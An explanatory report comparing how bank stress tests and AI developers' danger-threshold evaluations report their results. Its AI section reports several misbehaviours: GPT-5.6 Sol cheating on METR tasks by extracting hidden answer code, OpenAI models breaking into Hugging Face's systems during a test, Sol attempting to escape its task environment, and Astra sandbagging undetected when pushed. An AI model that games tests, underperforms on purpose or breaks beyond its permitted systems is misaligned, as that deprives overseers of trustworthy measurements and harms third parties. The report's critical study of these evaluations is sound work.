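Two other explanations fit the history since 2016 at least as well as the format does. One is who leads supervision at the Fed. From 2018 to 2021, under Quarles, the Fed disclosed more about its models, phased in changes to them and made the scenarios vary less from year to year. By Tarullo's account, the threats of legal action faded. They returned after Barr took over in 2022 and made the test modestly less predictable. After Bowman replaced him, the Board adopted much of what the associations had asked for.

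The slope does not explain the disputes on its own, because they did not grow steadily from 2020. They were loud in 2016, before the buffer, and quieter for several years around its introduction. Complaints varied with how predictable the test was, and the Fed conceded most when its leaders already sympathised with the banks.

The appeals fit this pattern less neatly. The Board refused all five appeals when Quarles, whom the industry generally liked, was in charge of supervision, and granted Goldman's under Barr. With so few cases, the merits of each appeal probably mattered more than the leadership.

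The other explanation is that the law changed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Tarullo had warned a month earlier that courts were becoming more hostile to regulators and that this could make the Fed more cautious. The Fed cited the changing legal landscape in its December 2024 announcement. An agency that fears losing in court may give in to an argument it would have resisted ten years earlier.

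The format still matters to the legal argument, because a formula that turns a model's output directly into a binding requirement makes the model look more like a rule, and rules need public comment. Under the old regime, the Fed could more easily describe an objection as a judgement about one bank's plan, although the banks considered suing over that too. Tarullo thought existing law supported the Fed's practice. No court has decided whether he was right, because the associations withdrew their case after getting most of what they wanted.

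## How do banks adapt to a fixed line and to a sliding scale?

A fixed line rewards a bank for finishing just above it, while a sliding scale rewards every reduction in projected loss, whether or not the bank's actual risk falls. Banks have adapted to their tests under both formats, but few studies can show how much the format mattered, because all banks in a given test faced the same one.

### What each format pays for

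A hurdle puts no pressure on banks well above it. With a hurdle of 5.5%, the hypothetical bank C, at 9.0%, could take more risk or pay out more capital, let its ratio fall by 3.5 points, and still pass.

The US stress capital buffer also works like a fixed line for banks at its 2.5% floor. Bank C's ratio falls by only 1.0 point, so C could add 1.5 points of projected loss without needing more capital.

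Both formats treat a reduction in a bank's projected loss the same way, however the bank achieves it. Selling risky loans also lowers the bank's real risk, but replacing them with loans whose risk the test's model underestimates may leave the bank riskier.

Banks can also time their adjustments, because the American and European tests start from a bank's year-end balance sheet. A bank could sell risky assets in December and buy similar ones back in January, which bankers call window dressing. Under the old US regime, extra capital on the test date helped a bank clear the minimum. Since 2020, extra capital has not lowered the requirement, because the buffer depends on how far the capital ratio falls in the test, not on where it starts. Selling risky assets before the test date can still lower the buffer, which lasts for a year.

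### Payouts under the old American test

The Federal Reserve's old regime gave banks a reason to finish just above the minimum, because they could have paid any spare capital to shareholders. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) summarises research by Gallardo and colleagues on this behaviour. As results became more stable from year to year, banks could predict the Fed's estimates more precisely and choose their payouts accordingly. Investment banks and other sophisticated firms stayed closest to the minimums. Shareholders seemed to reward ambitious payout requests even when the Fed at first rejected them, perhaps because a bank could submit a smaller plan before the Fed announced its decision.

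Banks also responded to a limit that was not in the rules. Supervisors informally limited dividends to 30% of a bank's payouts. Kohn and Liang found that dividends became a smaller part of payouts, at least partly because of this limit. Buybacks are easier to cut than dividends in a recession, so this shift probably made banks safer.

The 2020 formula gives banks another reason to prefer buybacks, because it counts four quarters of dividends but no buybacks. The bank in the earlier example has a 3.4% buffer and plans dividends and buybacks of 0.6% each. If it moves 0.2 points from dividends to buybacks, its buffer falls to 3.2% while its total payout stays the same.

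Comparisons of tested and untested banks are less informative about format. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for US banks. Sahin (2020), citing an earlier version, reports that tested banks lowered their dividends significantly more than the others. The tested banks were much larger, faced other new rules after the crisis, and were all under the pass/fail regime. The result therefore bears on stress testing in general and can't show whether a sliding scale would have had the same effect.

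### Hedges that work only in the test

The clearest case of a bank lowering its projected loss without lowering its risk is the "macro hedge". Barr describes banks in the late 2010s buying short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely.

Suppose a contract pays $1.4 billion if share prices halve within three months, and investors put the chance of this at one in 500. Ignoring the seller's profit, the contract costs about $2.8 million. If the test gives full credit for it, a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets can lower its projected loss by 0.2 percentage points by buying it. Under the current buffer, this would save the bank about $70 million a year, on the earlier assumption about the cost of shareholders' money.

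A real recession would last longer than three months, so the bank would have to keep renewing the contract. Once share prices had dropped sharply, investors might put the chance of reaching the trigger at one in ten, and three more months of protection would cost $140 million. The bank would probably stop buying it just when it was most likely to need it. Barr says the hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but were not credible protection, because they would have become too expensive to maintain. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges through ordinary supervision.

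Banks began using these hedges while the Fed still objected to capital plans, so a sliding scale was not necessary for this behaviour. But the 2020 formula rewards the same hedging at almost any bank above the floor, including one that does not want to raise its payouts. The Fed's new practice of counting the worse of two market shocks should make such hedges less useful to banks with large trading businesses, because a contract that covers only one of the shocks may not lower the result.

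### European banks and their own models

An EU bank can also change the model that produces its result. Niepmann and Stebunovs, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for such changes between the EBA's 2014 and 2016 tests. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. For 50 banks that took both tests, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated how loss rates moved with growth, unemployment and inflation in each country, and how sensitive each bank was to those movements. This gave them an approximate copy of each bank's loss models for each test, so they could apply the 2014 models to the 2016 test and vice versa.

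| Credit losses in the adverse scenario | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| With the 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each set of models projects lower losses for the test in which the banks used it. If the banks had simply become more optimistic, the 2016 models would have projected lower losses for both tests. With their old models, the banks would have projected losses about a third higher in 2016. The difference equaled 1.7% of CET1 capital for the average bank and an average of 15% for the ten banks that gained most.

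The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most also had the model changes that lowered losses most. When the scenario raised one bank's losses by about 10% more than another's, the first bank's model changes typically lowered its losses by about 14% more. This holds after allowing for changes in loan risk, as measured by risk weights.

Part of this relationship may come from the method. The estimate of how a bank's 2014 model would treat the 2016 scenario enters both sides of the comparison, with opposite signs. If that estimate is too high, the scenario looks harsher than it was and the model change looks more helpful. Estimation errors alone could therefore make banks appear to have offset the scenario.

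In the two days after the 2016 stress test results, shares rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their projected losses more, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. If investors had thought the loans were safer, that insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements, which are good for shareholders but worse for creditors.

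Banks can also have honest reasons to revise a model. The 2014 models explained 48% of the variation in actual losses across banks and years from 2013 to 2016, and the 2016 models explained 50%. This small overall improvement does not explain why the revisions helped some banks so much more than others.

Banks still had a reason to bias their models toward better results after the hurdle was removed in 2016, because the results still influenced supervisors' capital demands. The study covers only one pair of tests, so it can't show whether a hurdle would have led to more or less of this bias. It is better evidence about who should run the models, since the Fed runs its own and American banks can't change them.

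### Scrutiny, risk and lending

Supervisors can limit shading by questioning the figures banks submit. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the models of banks with less spare capital improved more between the two tests, and they suggest that supervisors may have checked these banks more closely.

Kok (2018), an ECB economist, discussed their paper in *Modelling Your Stress Away*, asking whether banks "game" the EBA's test. Kok later studied the checking itself with Carola Müller, Steven Ongena and Cosimo Pancaro in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (2023). They argue that supervisors' scrutiny during the test leads banks to take less risk. If so, this benefit comes from stress testing in general, since supervisors can question a bank's projections whether the test ends with a verdict, a number or a formula.

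Research on American banks also separates the effect of scrutiny from that of capital. *Stressed Banks*, as summarised by the University of Lausanne, puts the average capital requirement at 6.8% of assets for tested banks and 3% for others. Funding with more equity can cost a bank more, which may push it towards riskier, more profitable loans. The paper finds that closer monitoring of a bank's assets can weaken this incentive.

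Studies of lending reach different conclusions. Kohn and Liang reviewed the research and concluded that tested banks charged more for loans than other banks and made fewer risky ones. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* found that the most affected banks cut credit to small businesses, but that total small-business credit did not fall. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, found that tested banks issued shares and increased their lending overall, though they cut credit to some borrowers. All this research covers the years before the stress capital buffer, and Kohn and Liang warn that most studies can't separate the effects of the tests from those of other capital rules of the time.

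Changes after 2020 are difficult to measure because the buffer arrived during the pandemic. In June 2020 the Fed capped large banks' dividends and temporarily banned them from buying back shares. Marsh (2022), in *How Did Banks and Investors Respond to the 2020 Stress Test Results?*, found that supervisors' actions that year helped large banks build capital but may have held back their share prices. Officials imposed those limits as an emergency measure, so the results are weak evidence of how banks respond to a sliding scale.

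### The case for keeping the models secret

The Fed long withheld its stress test models, partly to stop banks from exploiting what the models missed. In 2022 it used 21 models and did not disclose their details to banks or the public, according to *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022). It has since opened its models to public comment.

Leitner and Williams examine when secrecy helps. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe portfolio, which always passes, and a risky one. The bank knows the risky portfolio's true value, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. If the bank fails, it has to switch to the safe portfolio and bears a cost. Suppose the risky portfolio is equally likely to be good, middling or bad, with these invented values:

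| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to society | €10 million | €6 million | -€10 million |
| Value to the bank | €12 million | €8 million | €4 million |
| Chance that it passes the test | 90% | 60% | 30% |

The bank gains even from the bad portfolio because other people bear part of the losses. If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank takes the risk whenever it knows it will pass. Society's average gain is (0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 - 0.3 × 10) / 3 = €3.2 million.

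If the estimate is secret and failing costs the bank €3 million, the bad portfolio is no longer worth trying, because the bank would expect to gain 0.3 × 4 = €1.2 million and lose 0.7 × 3 = €2.1 million. It still invests in the good and middling portfolios, and society's gain rises to €4.2 million.

Secrecy does harm if failing costs the bank €20 million. The bank then avoids the middling portfolio too, because its expected loss of €8 million exceeds its expected gain of €4.8 million. Society's gain falls to €3.0 million, less than if the regulator had revealed everything. If failing costs the bank only €1 million, it invests in all three portfolios. Secrecy then doesn't change society's gain, and revealing the estimate is better if each failure also has a cost for society.

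The regulator can reassure a cautious bank by making the test easier. Suppose a lower pass mark raises the chances of passing to 95%, 80% and 50% for the three portfolios. The bank with a €20 million cost now invests in the middling portfolio, and society's gain from that bank rises to about €4.8 million. But the bank with a €3 million cost now finds the bad portfolio worth trying, and society's gain from that bank drops from €4.2 million to €3.1 million. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can do better by revealing the model when banks differ enough and it must use the same pass mark for all of them.

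The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. For example, it could promise to tell a bank whenever the regulator's model gives an asset a very high value. A bank that hears nothing infers that the value is lower and becomes more careful. In the version published in 2023, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best even when the regulator is free to choose the pass mark, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk.

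Their model assumes a pass mark. A sliding scale strengthens the case for keeping the regulator's model secret. A bank that misjudges a secret model gets a somewhat higher capital requirement instead of a public failure, so fear should deter fewer good loans. A published model is also more useful to banks under a sliding scale, because nearly all those above the floor can use it to lower their requirements.

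Publishing the Fed's models could also make banks more alike. The Fed warned in a 2017 notice, quoted in *United They Fall*, that banks might adjust their businesses to the models and end up holding similar assets, which would leave the financial system more exposed to a single shock. Leitner and Williams think the same could happen even if the Fed only shows how its models treat sample loan portfolios, as it began to do in 2019, because banks may copy the samples.

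However, secrecy was never complete. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Glasserman and Tangirala, who found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. A bank could therefore learn a lot about the next test from its last result.

### A gatekeeper who cannot commit to a pass mark

Leitner and Williams assume that the regulator announces a pass mark and keeps to it. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies a gatekeeper who can't commit to one. The main example is an auditor who can reject a company's accounts but not write them, and an appendix applies the idea to bank stress tests.

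In stress-test terms, the bank chooses how much risk to take, and the regulator knows the right level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. The bank gains more from higher risk, but gets nothing if the regulator rejects its choice. The regulator loses 1 if it rejects a choice, and loses the square of the choice's distance from the right level if it approves. The regulator therefore approves anything within 1 of the right level. Before the bank chooses, the regulator can give it truthful information.

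| What the regulator reveals | What the bank chooses | Chance of approval | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 25% | 0.83 |
| The exact level | 1 above that level | 100% | 1.00 |
| Whether it is in 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | 2, 4 or 8 | 62.5% | 0.58 |
| Which of five equal ranges it is in | 1 above the bottom of the range | 100% | 0.25 |

If the regulator reveals nothing, the bank gambles on a high level and usually fails. If it reveals the exact level, the bank takes as much extra risk as the regulator will tolerate. A range guides the bank without showing exactly how far it can go. With five equal ranges, the bank no longer gains by gambling, because the bottom of the range plus 1 is always acceptable and anything higher might not be.

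The model could also explain why banks rarely fail. Matsuno notes that all 22 banks passed the 2025 US test and suggests that regulators may reveal just enough information for banks to choose acceptable levels of risk. High capital is a simpler explanation, and the Fed no longer formally passes or fails banks.

The theory comes close to describing the Fed's old qualitative objection, because banks could not tell in advance how serious a weakness had to be before supervisors would reject a plan. European supervisors also have discretion after they see a bank's result. The theory fits the US buffer less well, because the buffer's published formula leaves much less room for vagueness.

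In the model, the bank knows less than the regulator about the right level of risk, which is often not true of real banks. Matsuno finds that a gatekeeper has less influence if the other side has private information. In one of Matsuno's examples, a manager chooses a transaction worth 42 on average over one worth 48, because the auditor's guidance leaves more room to overstate the value of the first. Vague guidance might likewise lead a bank to prefer a business whose risks are harder to judge.

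### Idle capital and uncorrected errors

Banks argue that secrecy is costly because they have to prepare for a test they can't predict. According to Barr, large banks complained that the old US test led them to commit in advance to lower payouts and more capital. Suppose a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets holds an extra 0.5% in case the Fed's estimate is worse than its own. The extra capital is $3.5 billion, which at a cost of five percentage points comes to $175 million a year. Leitner and Williams take such complaints seriously, partly because other research has found that banks lend less when they are unsure how regulators will treat a loan.

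The main disagreement is over whether that capital is idle. It still absorbs losses in a real recession, and Barr expects the cushion to shrink if banks know the models. But if supervisors think banks need this extra protection, they can require it openly. Uncertainty about the Fed's estimates is a poor way to provide it, since the banks that find those estimates hardest to predict may not be the ones that need more capital.

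Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected, because banks can't point to an error in equations they haven't seen. Goldman Sachs's successful appeal in 2024 concerned only how the Fed had treated some of its past expenses. In a paper for a 2019 Federal Reserve conference, Guynn also argued that the public has an even stronger interest in transparency from officials it can't vote out than from elected ones.

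Barr replies that the Fed already published a good deal about its methods and phased in major model changes over two years. He compares full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. As an example, he says the supervisory stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies, became formulaic before 2008 and missed their growing risks.

In his October 2025 dissent, Barr also said the Board should have asked for comment on whether to disclose the models before it published them, because it can't take the details back unless the models change materially.

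## How do AI developers and testers report whether a model has crossed a danger threshold?

AI developers mostly announce verdicts, such as "reached" or "not reached", and publish some test scores beside them. They also use an intermediate verdict: they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work because of such a verdict. Outside testers mostly publish numbers.

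A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Each developer writes its own thresholds and runs most of the tests itself.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, where a model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical threshold, where it creates a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

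In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). OpenAI does not define "many". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The self-improvement threshold is more exact. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months.

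OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for further study, for example by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide the verdict. It must also treat every result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

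OpenAI used to rate models on four levels, but in 2025 it removed Low and Medium, saying they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that nearly every new model would be at least Medium. But it argues that the four levels gave readers a rough scale for comparing models and for asking how dangerous each step was. Readers now learn only whether a model is below High, at High or at Critical.

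### How a tester ends up unable to rule something out

Showing that a model is harmless is often easier than showing that it is dangerous. A developer can pick a task that any dangerous model could do. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger, provided the model was really trying. A model that passes may still lack other skills that a real attack needs.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would always pass the test, and a harmless one would pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%. The developer still thinks the model is probably harmless but can't rule out that it is dangerous.

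As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer has to find harder ones or rely on weaker evidence. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay critical of the AI company Anthropic, describes this happening with the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, Anthropic had set the threshold at a 100-fold speedup, and the model reached 427-fold in one setup. According to the essay, Anthropic then based its conclusion that the model could not work autonomously at a dangerous level mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff and on general impressions. A survey of 16 employees of the company selling the model is thin evidence for a safety verdict, though staff who use a model every day may be good judges of whether it could replace them.

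A developer that can't rule out a danger may, as a precaution, act as though the model had crossed the threshold. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic did this in 2025 when it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure that the model needed them. Coulton (2025), in the Bloomberg report *OpenAI*, described OpenAI making a similar assumption about its new models that December. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

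The article on gentic.news argues that thresholds set at the most extreme level of danger bias developers towards reporting "not crossed". A developer needs strong evidence to say that a model could help create a new biological weapon, so it keeps answering no while the evidence is mixed. The article recommends adding warning levels below the final threshold, because developers could establish sooner that a model had crossed them. OpenAI's old Medium level might have served this purpose if the company had attached a consequence to it.

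### What each verdict obliges OpenAI to do

| Verdict | What the 2025 framework requires |
|---|---|
| Not crossed | Usually nothing further |
| Likely to cross | Start work on safeguards before any formal finding |
| High | Sufficient safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Safeguards during development too; halt development until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires |

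The Safety Advisory Group has no formal finding of "cannot rule out", which in practice falls under the second row. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, even if the company never plans to release it.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to October 2026

OpenAI first used these rules at the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, and announced this one day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

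| Date | Verdict on cybersecurity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; monitored all uses in which the model acts through tools |
| 18 August | The same | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | The same | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
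| 3 September | Critical | Began the release, with the strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers |

The "cannot rule out" verdict led to monitoring that, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system flags a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

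OpenAI also gave a July incident as a reason for the pause. During a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's first restrictions came before the August finding, so only the additional restrictions on Astra can be traced directly to the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave some of the evidence for its verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and another that gave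 an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

These results are striking, but readers can't work out the verdict from them as they could from a bank's capital ratio and a hurdle. Attacks on one browser and one operating system don't show that a model can break into "many" critical systems. OpenAI's experts had to judge whether it could, and the company announced the conclusion but not how close the decision was.

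A Critical verdict also does not by itself determine whether the public gets the model, because OpenAI separately judges its safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough, but it did not publish a score at which it would have decided otherwise.

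The framework's rule on halting development is also hard to apply to this case. In 2025 OpenAI described the safeguards it expected at the High level but had not yet settled on a standard for the Critical level. It said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical abilities. When Astra arrived, OpenAI stopped the work that did not meet its new security rules and continued smaller runs that did. One can read those rules as the missing standard, in which case OpenAI kept its promise, though it wrote them under pressure after it already had the model.

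Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a new version of the framework was in progress. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

That article covers the second use of the Critical label, in a release that looked much more routine. OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Terra available to ChatGPT users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and to outside developers, at half the price of the model it replaced, and suggested using it to copy invoices into accounting software. Eight weeks earlier, a Critical verdict had led to weeks of delay and special access rules. Terra has the protections built for Astra, so OpenAI did not have to repeat most of that work, and the same verdict had a much smaller effect on what the company did.

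### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses each model under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.)

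The policy has two weapons thresholds: CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still put protections in place for both, according to gentic.news. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. A reader who saw only "CB-2 not reached" would have underestimated both the model's abilities and the company's caution.

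The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, the earlier wording was about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, the test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, which should make verdicts easier to check, but the threshold also looks harder to reach. A model could save a team of experts months of work without being able to replace the best of them. If the threshold moved, "not reached" verdicts from before and after the change do not mean quite the same thing.

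Some of Anthropic's verdicts compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable existing model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reaches much the same conclusion about that model compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose "very low" alignment risk. Such comparisons save a great deal of testing when a company releases a new model every few weeks, but a mistake about the first model carries over to every model judged against it.

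Developers can revise a verbal grade such as "very low" in response to news that would not change a yes-or-no verdict. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's policy previously included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on published plans for Anthropic's safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

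The argument for the change is that if Anthropic pauses while a rival is a month behind, the rival will soon have a model with the same dangerous abilities, perhaps with weaker protections. Anthropic would have given up its business and its influence over industry practice without making the public safer. If Anthropic has a long lead, a pause does delay the danger, so the promise still makes sense in that case.

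The condition may never hold when it matters. Suppose three developers are within a few weeks of one another. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Outsiders can't easily check how far ahead a company is, since the strongest models are often unreleased. The old promise was probably too hard for one company to keep alone, and Anthropic was right to say so before it had to break the promise. But dropping it removed the point at which outsiders could have held the company to a definite action.

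OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of this kind. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Voluntary pauses continued after February. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The companies chose when to stop and for how long, with more freedom than a pledge tied to a threshold would have allowed.

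### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates the horizon from the model's results on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR gave a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Horizons show how far apart models are, and the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

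In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
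| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, so the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks. Counting it as success gives 80%, so the horizon is longer. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives four out of six, or 67%, but that rate is based on fewer tasks. In METR's real test, leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

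None of the three rules is obviously correct. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from months earlier, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the choice of counting rule alone would have decided the verdict.

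METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement, but it still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is reasonable, since evidence from several sources can support a firm conclusion when one number can't. But the judgement is harder for others to check than a time horizon, because some of the scores came from OpenAI.

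A model could cheat to raise its score, but it could also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to do so, and found no sign that Astra usually behaves this way. The possibility of sandbagging weakens every "not reached" verdict that relies on a model failing a test. Under the framework, OpenAI must either work around sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

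### The UK AI Security Institute's counts

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, measures a model's hacking ability with a simulated computer network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The institute reports how many of the model's attempts complete the attack and how many steps it completes on average.

The two figures can rank models differently. Suppose one model finishes all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and gets stuck after ten steps in the other eight. Its average is (2 × 32 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 14.4 steps. Another model never finishes but reaches step 24 every time, so it averages 24. An attacker who needs only one success would prefer the first model. Someone looking for early warning might worry more about the second, because a small improvement could let it finish every attempt.

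Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since a model that finishes two of them might have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Publishing the count at least lets readers see this uncertainty. The average number of steps completed also shows progress before any attempt succeeds, unlike a count of completed attacks.

### Who runs the tests and who decides

| Body | What it reports | Who runs the tests | Who acts on the result |
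|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Verdicts, with some scores | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic | Verdicts and worded risk levels | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR | Time horizon with a range, and a judgement | METR, with access from the developer | The developer |
| AI Security Institute | Attempts completed and average steps | The institute | The developer |

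Neither outside tester can stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

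METR is more independent, but it works under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the Sol report before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it had changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private data. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

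OpenAI has since added checks at more points. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, whether or not it has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI says it has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post says the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not see all of them.

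Developers also have separate legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but defines catastrophic risk differently. Whether it applies to a model also depends on how much computing power the developer used in training, which is easier to measure than dangerous ability but only a rough guide to it. A model can therefore fall under one framework and not the other.

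### A shared number for every developer

Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

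Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the words that come next is 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely words. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, for example, give a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

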